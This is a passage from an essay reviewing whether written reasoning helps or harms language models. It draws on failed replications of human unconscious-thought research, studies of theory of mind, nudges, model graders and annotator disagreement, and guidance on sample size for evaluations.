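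The prediction follows from the number of steps and the error rate, and it would be the same if a person or a calculator made errors at that rate. The labels "intuition" and "reasoning" therefore add nothing to it.

**Limits of attention** would make errors more frequent as the text grows. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, and when there are more of them it may give each one too little weight. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this mainly with puzzles in which the model rearranges a row of 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbors. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50.

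A constant error rate doesn't fit these numbers. If GPT-4o has a 78% chance of surviving ten steps, it should survive 30 steps with a probability of 0.78³, or 47%, and 50 steps with 0.78⁵, or 29%. The real figures are lower. Guo and colleagues therefore let the error rate grow with each step:

error at step d = 0.02 + 0.001 × d.

The chance of making no error in m steps is then at most about

exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1)).

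This gives 77% for 10 steps, 34% for 30 and 10% for 50. The close match is expected because the researchers chose the two numbers to fit GPT-4o's results, but a statistical test on 5,000 puzzles also favored a growing error rate over a constant one.

It is less certain that attention is the cause. In five open models, accuracy fell as attention spread more widely, with correlations of about −0.7. But both spread and errors increase with depth, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The researchers estimate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. They attribute the rest to a weakening of attention to the important tokens, which they did not measure.

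The experiment also doesn't show that extra reasoning makes a given puzzle harder, because deeper puzzles are both more difficult and need more steps to solve. When the researchers asked models to reason longer about the same puzzles, accuracy rose by about one point. Telling the models the ideal number of steps added 3.6 to 6.9 points. Letting them use a program that searches for the solution helped far more, raising success on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps from 17–42% to 76–94%.

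Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 ideal solutions, and it improved by only 0.9 points. They see this as a further sign of a built-in limit. But the result comes from one small model, and a larger one trained on more examples might do better.

Of the four explanations, this one is closest to dual-process theory, since Type 2 thinking also depends on a limited working memory. Here the comparison suggests a test. If a model's written reasoning resembles Type 2 thinking, a second task, such as keeping a list of digits up to date, should harm its reasoned answers more than its immediate ones. The attention account alone doesn't require that difference. There is little evidence either way, though the Llama models that Russin and colleagues tested had trouble with two analogies at once even when they answered without written steps.

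**Loss of a good first answer** seems the most like human overthinking. Tang suggests this happened on the riddles that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong only when they reasoned. Some chains of thought in the counting task also fit this pattern, reaching the simple answer partway through and then returning to the distractors.

The explanation can easily just restate the result. If a model gets nearly 100% right without reasoning and 85% with it, it must have lost some answers it would otherwise have got right. The explanation adds something only if the model first reaches the right answer and then changes it. Researchers could check this by stopping the chain of thought as soon as an answer appears. If the early answers are more accurate than the final ones, the model is abandoning correct answers, but if they are equally wrong, the distractors misled it from the start.

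This may not happen often. One study that Hu and colleagues review found that when reasoning models recheck their work, they mostly confirm it and rarely change the final answer. More often, this type of overthinking just wastes tokens. In a related error, a model derives the correct result step by step and then writes down a different one. This happened in 42 of the 132 failures on simple text procedures in *Humanity's First Exam*. Of those 132 failures, 111 came from the smallest models.

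Dual-process theory is more useful here because it describes how a second thought can replace a first one. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that long, redundant reasoning often begins when a model's first answer conflicts with its later reasoning. In De Neys's model, people deliberate when two intuitions are almost equally strong. If the same holds for language models, reasoning should overturn correct answers mainly when the right answer was only slightly ahead. Researchers could measure that lead by turning reasoning off and comparing the probabilities the model gives to each answer. The prediction doesn't require two systems, only competition between answers, so it also follows from the single-process theory of Leibo and colleagues, who use entropy to measure the same competition.

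## What reasoning does to evaluations, social inferences and biases

When a task has a checkable answer, researchers can count how often longer reasoning leads to it. But many judgments, such as choosing an apartment, guessing why a friend smiled or deciding which of two stories is better, have no agreed procedure or answer key. For these judgments, "better" can mean that a model agrees with people more often, is more consistent with itself, or is more often correct by some outside standard.

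A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a model that always prefers the longer of two answers is perfectly consistent, because repeating the question or swapping the answers never changes its choice. It agrees with people whenever they prefer the longer answer. But if the answers are mathematical proofs, it may do no better than chance at picking the valid one.

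### Inferring what other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to infer other people's beliefs, desires and intentions. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three multiple-choice tests of this ability in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. HiToM uses stories in which people move objects, leave rooms and sometimes lie. Its hardest questions ask, for example, where Emma thinks Owen thinks Ethan thinks Olivia thinks the pumpkin is. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wider range of feelings and intentions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with reasoning.

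| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

Reasoning models did worse in every pair on ToMATO, better in every pair on ToMBench, and had mixed results on HiToM. The Qwen rows are the cleanest comparisons because the same model answered with reasoning on and off.

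Reasoning length mattered most on HiToM. o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest, while effort made almost no difference on the other two tests. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6%, well above its scores with full reasoning or none.

The answer options also caused problems for reasoning models. A HiToM question can list 15 containers where a pumpkin might be, and reasoning models often went through the list trying to justify one of them instead of working out the answer from the story. When the researchers removed the options, R1 improved from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B with reasoning improved from 48.1% to 62.9%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B dropped from 55.7% to 51.0%.

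Hiding the options until the model had finished reasoning also helped on HiToM, but not on the other tests. A question such as why one child smiled at another has many plausible answers, so a model that reasons without seeing the options may settle on one that isn't listed.

Gong, Li and colleagues compare ordinary models to System 1 and reasoning models to System 2. They suggest that long reasoning about other people's minds often replaces a correct first intuition, because the reasoning steps are hard to verify. They recommend building models that adapt the amount of reasoning to the question.

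A simpler possible explanation for their data is that R1 ran out of tokens before answering some questions, which it would then presumably get wrong however good its reasoning was. The researchers limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so a model would reach that limit after about 8,000 characters. R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters.

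That would explain why accuracy fell at higher effort and why forcing an early answer helped. It might also explain the gain from removing the options, if models then had less to write about. Counting the answers that reached the limit would test this explanation.

Long reasoning hurt performance most on HiToM, the most rule-governed of the three tests, where the answers follow from who was in the room for each move and whom they believed. Reasoning models did better in every comparison on ToMBench, which includes much vaguer questions about feelings and intentions. These results also fit poorly with the idea that social reasoning suffers because it is hard to verify. The HiToM losses look more like the losses on logic puzzles than a special weakness in understanding people.

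The System 1 and System 2 labels are also too flexible here. Asking the models to think step by step raised DeepSeek V3's HiToM score from 66.5% to 72.3%, and Qwen3-32B's, with its reasoning mode off, from 52.5% to 64.7%. These starting scores differ from those in the main comparison. Gong, Li and colleagues describe the result as a System 1-like model outperforming System 2-like deliberation. But most researchers who use these labels would call any model that writes out its steps System 2. By that definition, the result shows that a moderate amount of System 2 thinking helps.

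The best evidence for switching between modes comes from the fourth-order questions. Qwen3-32B answered 58 of them correctly in both modes, another 49 only with reasoning and another 39 only without. Always choosing the right mode would have produced 146 correct answers, compared with 107 for always reasoning and 97 for never reasoning. But two attempts at hard questions will succeed on partly different ones by chance alone, so a real selector would gain less. Switching could also help without there being two systems, because any two methods that make different mistakes can complement each other.

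### Nudges in an online store

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people's choices without removing any option. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* describes an experiment with 3,600 shopping agents, programs in which a language model operates a website. Each agent bought groceries for a meal with friends, choosing between two products in each of six categories.

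For some agents, the store preselected one product in each category. For others, it labeled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. A control group saw neither nudge. The researchers used six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and set reasoning to "none" for half of the agents and "high" for the rest. Each product was nudged for half of the agents, so they would pick the nudged product 50% of the time if the nudges had no effect.

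Both nudges, preselecting a product and adding a satisfaction label, worked very well. Agents without reasoning kept the preselected product 92% of the time, and reasoning reduced this to 86%. Without reasoning, agents chose the product with the satisfaction label 96% of the time, and reasoning increased this to 98%.

The researchers had predicted both changes from dual-process theory. They classed preselection as a Type 1 nudge, which works automatically, and the satisfaction label as a Type 2 nudge, which works only if someone reflects on it. The correct prediction supports the theory, but the size of the effects does not. If the label depended on reflection, it should have influenced agents with reasoning turned off much less, yet they followed it almost every time.

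A single process could produce the same pattern. The satisfaction label is a reason to prefer a product and preselection is not, so an agent that writes out reasons for its choice may rely more on the label and less on the preselection.

The effect of reasoning also varied widely between models. Reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, which removed the preselection effect entirely. It increased GPT-5.4-mini's preference for the labeled product from 91% to 99%. Reasoning weakened the preselection effect mainly in the larger models and strengthened the label effect mainly in the smaller ones, but the researchers had not planned this comparison and treat it as tentative.

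The experiment shows that reasoning changes which cues influence a choice, but it isn't clear that either change made the choices better or worse, because there was no outside standard for judging them. The agents picked their "preferred" products from a picture and a short description. If the satisfaction label is true, a sensible shopper might well use it. And if two kinds of pasta are equally good, keeping the preselected one does no harm.

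Dual-process theories also predict that slow thinking reduces stereotyping. Abramski and colleagues looked for this effect in their word networks for people and two small models. They measured gender bias by how strongly one word activated others through the network's links. For people, bias was lower in the two System 2 networks than in the System 1 network. The models showed no consistent pattern. But they didn't vary how much the models reasoned, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning makes a model less biased.

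### Models that grade other models' answers

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another, both to compare models and to train them. The grader usually reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Graders can have a position bias, meaning they favor whichever answer comes first (or second).

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as graders with reasoning on and off. It used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with the better answer labeled, and presented each pair in both orders. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

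| Measure | Reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on ordinary chat | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Correct on difficult chat | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Correct on safety | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Correct on reasoning problems | 77.1 | 96.1 |
| Consistent when the answers swap places | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Consistent when told that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Consistent when the worse answer is padded | 73.9 | 83.5 |

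Reasoning improved every measure here, with the largest gain on reasoning problems, where a grader can check each answer's steps. On safety questions, though, a detailed list of criteria without reasoning did better than reasoning, with 95.3% accuracy. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety even with reasoning.

Reasoning made this grader less responsive to claims about what other people prefer, but it made the shopping agents slightly more responsive to the satisfaction label, perhaps because the grader could compare the two answers while the shopping agents had little other information. The experiments also used different models, so this explanation is only a guess.

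More reasoning doesn't help every model grade better. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at its default setting and 10,400 at its high setting. Its pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with the reference verdicts 84% of the time at both settings, but the cost of 200 gradings rose from $7.07 to $28.61. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at its lowest setting to 84% at its highest, matching Gemini's.

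Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured graders' consistency without labels. The graders compared every pair among six answers to a question, in both orders. The researchers counted the pairs for which the two orders produced incompatible verdicts, and checked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent model, contradicted itself on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when one model had written all six answers. Greater reasoning effort made GPT-OSS-120B more consistent, but the researchers call the gain minor. Having graders write one fixed set of criteria for each question helped more, cutting contradictions by 16.1%. Without fixed criteria, a grader might reward detail in one comparison and brevity in the next.

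People gave incompatible verdicts on 33% of the harder pairs, but different people judged the two orders, so this figure includes disagreements between people as well as position bias. It doesn't show that an individual is less consistent than Gemini.

### When consistency and agreement with people diverge

Model graders can consistently favor one kind of writing when human readers don't. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by reasoning models and ordinary models. Seven students read 60 pairs, and a panel of model graders scored the same stories. The graders favored the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, but the students gave it only 55.2% of their votes.

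The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a sensitive grader could detect a slight advantage in every pair even if readers' votes were almost evenly split. But that can't explain the results for the DeepSeek stories, where the graders preferred R1's story to V3's in 95% of pairs while the students gave R1 only 42.9% of their votes. The students also agreed very little with one another, so there was no clear human verdict for the graders to match. The experiment varied reasoning only in the writers, so it doesn't show that reasoning caused the graders' bias.

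*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found something similar with analyses of human rights cases. Three model graders agreed with one another much more than three people did about how comprehensive the analyses were, but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33). The low agreement among the people would also tend to weaken these correlations.

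Repeating a question doesn't remove a shared or systematic bias. A grader that favors the first answer will still favor it on average after many trials. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), graders gave the same verdict on repeated trials 86% of the time, while different graders agreed with one another 76% of the time.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, provide an example in which reasoning improved one kind of consistency and reduced agreement with people. They asked four older models to score answers from 1 to 9, with or without a short chain of thought. A model gives each possible score a probability, so the researchers could look at the whole spread of scores as well as the most likely one. They calculated the average as

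mean score = Σ s × p(s),

where p(s) is the probability of the score s.

Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 40% chance of scoring 8, and gives answer B a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 40% chance of scoring 6. The answers tie on their most likely score, 7, but their means are 7.4 and 6.6, which correctly show a slight preference for A. If the model first writes a chain of thought and then gives both answers a 7 with near certainty, that preference disappears.

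This is roughly what happened to Llama 3.1 8B on MT-Bench, in a test using only answer pairs on which all the human judges agreed. Writing a chain of thought reduced the typical spread of the model's scores from 0.093 to 0.068, on a scale from 0 to 1. But it also reduced how often the model's mean scores matched the human preference, from 81.5% to 78.7%.

The narrower spread shows only that the score was more predictable after one particular chain of thought. A different chain might have led to a different score. Across all the models and tests, mean scores matched the labels better without a chain of thought in 30 of 40 comparisons. But a chain of thought usually helped when models only had to say which answer was better, so these results don't contradict those of Jayarao and colleagues, who asked newer models for a verdict.

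### Predicting when people will disagree

A model's agreement with people can mean that it predicts the majority's opinion or that it predicts how opinions are divided. If 60% of people find a comment hateful and 40% don't, a model that confidently answers "hateful" matches the majority but doesn't reflect the 40% who disagree.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models what proportion of people would apply a label to a text. The labels concerned hate speech, emotions and which of two chatbot replies was more helpful. They made 50 matched comparisons between DeepSeek's R1 family of reasoning models and ordinary models built on the same base models.

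On texts that divided people, the reasoning models predicted the split better in only 18% of comparisons. Forcing them to reason for longer didn't reliably help. But when the researchers repeatedly asked for the most likely label instead of a proportion, the reasoning models predicted the majority better in 62.5% of comparisons.

Ni and colleagues cite work by Nordgren and Dijksterhuis for the idea that reasoning can harm decisions whose criteria are hard to put into words. But in Ni and colleagues' own results, asking the ordinary models to write a chain of thought improved their predictions for divisive texts in 70% of comparisons. This suggests a different cause, since putting reasons into words was not harmful in itself.

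The researchers suggest that training on problems with a single correct answer taught the reasoning models to look for one. In 85% of a small sample of cases, the reasoning model focused on the labeling instructions and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds.

### Choosing among options with many attributes

The closest test of deliberation without attention would give a model four cars or apartments with twelve attributes each and compare its choices with and without reasoning. No one seems to have published such an experiment in 2025 or 2026.

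Several other studies test whether models can imitate or serve people's preferences, but don't seem to test whether reasoning improves the choice. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) examines choices between standard and premium products, such as jams, based only on price and quality. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) uses models to pick flights or exam schedules that suit a person's stated wishes. In *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), models stand in for customers and choose among products with several attributes.

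*One for All* (2025) tested models on decisions such as evaluating suppliers by several criteria. Giving the models examples helped more when the prompt also stated how much each criterion mattered. This points to a difficulty in designing the missing experiment. If the prompt gives a tall driver's weights for legroom, handling and the rest, the best car is the one with the highest weighted total. Reasoning would probably help, but for the same reason it helps with arithmetic. Without weights, there may be no correct choice, which is also a problem for the human experiments that identified the best car by counting good attributes.

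A dominant option, like the best car in Calvillo and Penaloza's experiments, would be the correct answer however the attributes are weighted, but current models might pick it too easily for reasoning to make a difference. Researchers could instead measure consistency by checking whether a model picks the same car when the 48 facts appear in a different order. They could also measure agreement with people by asking buyers to describe what they want and choose a car, then checking whether the model chooses the same one.

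## What the failed replications imply for claims about models

Without a direct test of language models on the car or apartment task, the failed replications can affect claims about models only through an argument by analogy. The argument has four premises:

1. Unconscious thought theory predicts that people choose better among complex options after distraction than after deliberation.
2. The prediction failed when researchers tested enough people.
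3. Some claims about language models rest on the theory.
4. A model's unwritten processing resembles human unconscious thought in the ways that matter.

If all four are true, those claims about models have less support than they appeared to have.

### Do the premises hold?

The theory clearly makes the prediction, and Dijksterhuis and Nordgren also expect distraction to beat an immediate choice.

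The claim that the prediction failed needs some qualification, because the replication with 399 students makes a large advantage for distraction very unlikely but does not rule out a small one, and some other experiments have favored distraction. In *Assessment of Unconscious Decision Aids Applied to Complex Patient-Centered Medical Decisions* (2015), people chose the best medical treatment more often after three minutes of distraction than immediately, though their ratings of the treatments did not differ significantly. In *Similar Effects for Resting State and Unconscious Thought* (2018), people chose among jobs more accurately after distraction than after deliberation. But people who chose immediately were as accurate as those who were distracted, which suggests that the difference arose because deliberation reduced accuracy. A few such results could be expected by chance even if distraction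 never helped, since Nieuwenstein and colleagues had found 129 published comparisons of distraction and deliberation by 2015.

Few claims about models rest on unconscious thought theory. The clearest example of one that does is the "chain of unconscious thought" that Gong and colleagues proposed. Ni and colleagues also cited related work when they suggested that reasoning can harm some judgments. Most researchers who write about intuition in models rely on dual-process theory or on experiments with models. For example, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* compares models' loss of accuracy in long chains of thought to human overthinking, but its evidence for the loss comes from models.

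The resemblance between models and people is the most doubtful premise, but researchers can't rely on the theory whether or not the resemblance holds. If a model's hidden processing is unlike human unconscious thought, the theory wouldn't support claims about models even if the studies had replicated. If the two are alike, the failed replications remove that support.

The resemblance does determine how far the human results should change anyone's mind about models. Let T be the theory and M a claim about models, such as that hidden reasoning is especially good for complex choices. If the human experiments bear on M only through T, then

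change in P(M) = [P(M if T is true) − P(M if T is false)] × change in P(T).

Suppose someone gives M a probability of 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.4 if it is false. If the replications lower their confidence in the theory from 0.7 to 0.2, their confidence in M falls from 0.54 to 0.44. Someone who sees no connection between people and models would give M the same probability whether or not the theory is true, so the replications would not change their confidence in M.

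### Which claims lose support

Gong and colleagues' claim that models "may possess beneficial unconscious thought" now depends on their own measurements. The failed replications in people don't change the finding that the prompt shortened models' answers, but they do remove the group's theoretical reason for expecting silent reasoning to work especially well on complex problems.

The failed replications don't refute dual-process theory, which never predicted that a word search would improve people's choices. Supporters of unconscious thought also keep the two theories apart. *Not Merely Experiential* (2017) tested whether distraction helps by strengthening an intuitive, emotion-based system. The researchers led some people to rely on that system and others on rational thinking, and reported that distraction helped both groups, but helped the rational group more. If they are right, unconscious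 thought is different from System 1, so evidence against it is not evidence against System 1.

Measured losses of accuracy in models also have to be judged on their own data. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned at length and then miscounted an apple and an orange, Gema and colleagues compared its answer with a known total, which doesn't depend on any study of car buyers. The human and model findings share only the slogan "think less, choose better", so the failure to replicate the effect in people is no reason to dismiss the losses in models, and those losses don't make the human effect more believable.

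### How a model's situation differs from a person's

The conditions in the human experiments have only rough equivalents in a model.

| What people did | Closest condition for a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose immediately | Answer without writing anything first | The model still has every fact in its prompt |
| Thought from memory | Reason in writing after the facts are gone | Models normally keep the facts |
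| Thought with the facts in view | Reason in writing with the facts in the prompt | Few human experiments included this condition |
| Did a puzzle, then chose | Process irrelevant text, then answer | The model may work on the choice during the text |

Deliberators usually had to think about 48 facts that they could no longer see. Lassiter, Lindberg and colleagues (2009) argued in *The Deliberation-Without-Attention Effect* that this explains their poor choices, because trying to reconstruct an impression from memory may only make it worse. When the researchers told people to memorize the facts instead of forming an impression, deliberation worked better than distraction. Waroquier, Marchiori and colleagues (2010) similarly suggested in *Is It Better to Think Unconsciously or to Trust Your First Impression?* that deliberation can spoil a good first impression.

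A model with the 48 facts in its prompt can draw on all of them for every token it writes. It may give too much weight to the wrong ones, but it doesn't have to remember which car had good mileage. If the human deliberators chose worse because of poor recall, their results give no reason to expect deliberation to hurt models in the same way.

A model that answers directly has no equivalent of the extra minutes that distracted participants had before choosing, so its answers correspond to immediate choices. If those answers were better than reasoned ones, the result would be evidence for first impressions rather than unconscious thought.

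Irrelevant text before the answer resembles distraction more closely, and it sometimes helps. Brauer and colleagues found that it helped even Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model. When they suppressed its written reasoning, adding filler raised its accuracy on chains of equations from 31% to 46%. But a row of dots, unlike a two-back task, leaves the model free to work on the question.

People may have made up their minds before the period of thought or distraction begins. Psychologists can't easily check this, so *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect* (2021) had to rely on asking people what they were thinking about during the interval.

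A standard language model processes each fact in a prompt using only the text up to that point. If the buyer's priorities and the request to choose come first, the model can evaluate each fact for that buyer as it goes, but if they come at the end, it has to process the facts without that information. Researchers can therefore allow or prevent an early decision by moving a few sentences, which gives them more control than telling people to "form an impression" does.

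### How large an experiment has to be

The human experiments also offer lessons about method, and these apply to models whether or not the two think alike. The most important is about size. Suppose the true success rates in two separate groups are p₁ and p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

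people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The gap of 62% against 31% in the supporters' six experiments takes about 37 people per group to detect. A true gap of 62% against 58%, about what the 2015 replication found, would take about 2,350.

| True success rates | People needed per group | Chance of detection with 20 per group | Chance of detection with 200 per group |
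|---|---|---|---|
| 62% and 31% | 37 | 54% | Over 99% |
| 62% and 50% | 265 | 12% | 68% |
| 62% and 58% | 2,350 | 6% | 13% |

The first car study in the 2006 *Science* article had about 20 people per group. With success rates near 60%, groups of 20 must differ by about 30 percentage points for the result to be significant. If the true difference were 4 points, every significant result would exaggerate it at least sevenfold.

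Each person also made only one choice, and each condition had different people. Nieuwenstein and colleagues call this combination "a potent recipe for spurious results" in small samples, because the groups may differ by chance in concentration, motivation and knowledge of cars.

In experiments on models, the questions take the place of the people. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula for the number of questions:

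n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect between conditions A and B, ω² is the variance of the true difference across questions, σ² is the variance of a model's score across repeated answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers per question. With one answer per question and unrelated scores in the two conditions, the formula reduces to the one for two groups of people.

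Models have two advantages here. The same model can answer the same questions in both conditions, which usually makes ω² much smaller. It can also answer each question many times with no memory of its earlier answers, whereas people "cannot completely forget their previous thoughts" (Sida Wang, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025). In Wang's example, a test of 164 programming questions called HumanEval, a comparison that ignores pairing can detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

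Repeated answers can't fully replace more questions, however. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference researchers can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, an unlimited number of answers would lower it only to 6.6.

Treating ten answers to each of 198 questions as 1,980 separate observations would hide this limit and make the result look far too certain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half of what it should be, a result reported as p = .05 should have a p-value of about .33.

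### Conditions discovered afterward and results left out

Some of the conditions that supporters listed as favoring distraction may have been chance findings. Someone who runs independent tests on eight irrelevant features at the 5% level has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one that seems to matter.

Such accidental findings are even more likely in research on models, because each experiment can vary the model, prompt, benchmark and effort level. Comparing six models with one another takes 15 pairwise comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses six models and 1,497 shared questions to show why researchers need to pair results by question and correct for the number of comparisons. If someone reports that reasoning harms only mid-sized models, and only on puzzles with several distractors, that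 is still a hypothesis to test in a new experiment.

Testing a method on new data can show where it fails. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) developed a simple correction for how studies measure the benefit of reasoning. The correction worked well on competition math but did not help on HotpotQA, a benchmark they had set aside until they finished all their other analyses.

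Selective reporting is also a risk, especially since trying another prompt costs much less than recruiting another group of students. A researcher could try 40 prompts and publish only the most striking result.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two safeguards. The first is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions. The samples have no true difference, so a method that keeps finding one is faulty. The second is to decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible.

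### Direct answers that contain reasoning

An experiment also has to create the conditions it is meant to compare. Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 published comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer.

They asked 29 models to give only the final answer. On the school math problems in GSM8K, 43% of the answers were longer than 16 tokens, and 63% of those contained a reasoning step. They then forced direct answers by writing the opening of each answer and letting the model generate at most 16 more tokens.

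The method used to get direct answers from a model can change the conclusion. For Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, a chain of thought raised accuracy on competition math by 2.7 points over requested direct answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. Showing models five solved examples seemed to lower their GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points when direct answers were requested and to raise it by 2.9 points when they were forced. The examples had nearly stopped the models from reasoning in their requested answers, and that reasoning had been helping their accuracy.

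The right method depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to pay for a chain of thought should compare it with the answers users would otherwise get, including any reasoning in them. Researchers making a claim about what a model can work out silently need to force it to answer without writing out its reasoning.

### Reasoning length that nobody assigned

Studies of models that compare answers that happen to be long or short have the same weakness as the IKEA study.

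Suppose a model answers easy questions in 500 tokens and gets 90% right, and answers hard ones in 4,000 tokens and gets 40% right. Length will seem to reduce accuracy even if it has no effect on any question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) avoids this problem by generating 16 chains of thought for each question and comparing only answers to the same question. Even then, longer answers may be less accurate because the model writes more when an attempt has already gone wrong.

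In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) compared shorter and longer answers that followed the same plan. For one small Qwen model, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25 in the raw data, but nearly none among answers with the same plan. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer answers were only about half a point less accurate.

This is good evidence that wordiness does little harm by itself. But if longer reasoning does harm by leading a model to replace a good plan with a bad one, comparing only answers with the same plan can't detect it. To measure the whole effect, researchers have to assign the reasoning length at random and check that the model's reasoning was the assigned length.

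### A fair test with language models

Researchers could directly test whether models show anything like deliberation without attention. Each question would describe a buyer and four cars. Complex questions would list twelve properties per car and simple questions would list four, because the theory predicts opposite results for the two.

The question has to include the buyer's priorities. *Methodological pitfalls of the Unconscious Thought paradigm* (Waroquier, Marchiori and colleagues, 2009) criticized the original task for ignoring them, even though people do not consider all the properties equally important. Counting favorable attributes is no better as a standard for language models. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), a rule that counted which option was better on more attributes predicted language models' choices 17% less accurately than a model fitted to their earlier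 choices.

The buyer could give numerical weights in half of the questions, though those questions would partly test addition. The other half could avoid arithmetic by giving only an order of importance, with cars chosen so that one wins under any weights in that order. Suppose legroom matters most, then handling, mileage and the radio. Car A has good legroom and mileage, and car B has good handling and a good radio. Counting good features gives a tie, but A is better because legroom outweighs handling and mileage outweighs the radio.

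Every model would answer every question in three ways:

- **Directly**, with a forced answer that leaves no room for reasoning.
- **After reasoning** in writing.
- **After irrelevant text** as long as the model's own reasoning on that question.

The irrelevant text is the kind of matched control Wenshuo Wang recommends, although filler doesn't let a model build on earlier results as written reasoning does. The kind of filler matters too. Jang and colleagues found that more than 64 padding tokens severely lowered accuracy in most of their models. Researchers should therefore choose at least two kinds in advance, such as counting and a passage about another subject, and report the results for each.

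The facts would stay visible for half the questions and disappear for the rest. Because a model in a new conversation keeps nothing, not even the impression a person keeps of a car after its description is gone, it would first write a short note about each car. The software would then start a new conversation containing the notes and the buyer's priorities, with or without the original facts. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, tested a memory aid for deliberators to address the same problem in people.

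Each question should appear four times, with the best car in a different position each time. The models in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) tended to prefer either option A or option B regardless of the options' attributes, and reasoning doesn't reliably remove this bias. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a chain of thought raised the estimated position bias of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.17 to 2.63 and reversed the direction of Qwen3 8B's. If the best car were usually listed first, such a change in bias could make reasoning look helpful or harmful even if the model compared the cars no better or worse.

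Miller's illustrative variances suggest that about 1,700 questions with four answers each would be enough to detect a 3-point difference. Showing that a difference is smaller than 3 points would take about 1,850 questions, so 2,000 would be a reasonable target for each main comparison.

The questions should also be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that reasoning length mattered mainly for questions that a model got right only some of the time. Researchers could use a pilot study to set the overall difficulty, for instance by narrowing the best car's lead. They should not use it to pick individual questions, because dropping those that the model did well on when answering directly would bias the comparison against direct answers.

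Before the main experiment, researchers should publish the questions, prompts, models, main comparisons and rules for excluding answers. The choice of models is limited because users can no longer switch off reasoning in some leading ones.

### What each result would mean

The researchers should also state in advance which result would support which view.

| Result on complex choices | What it would support |
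|---|---|
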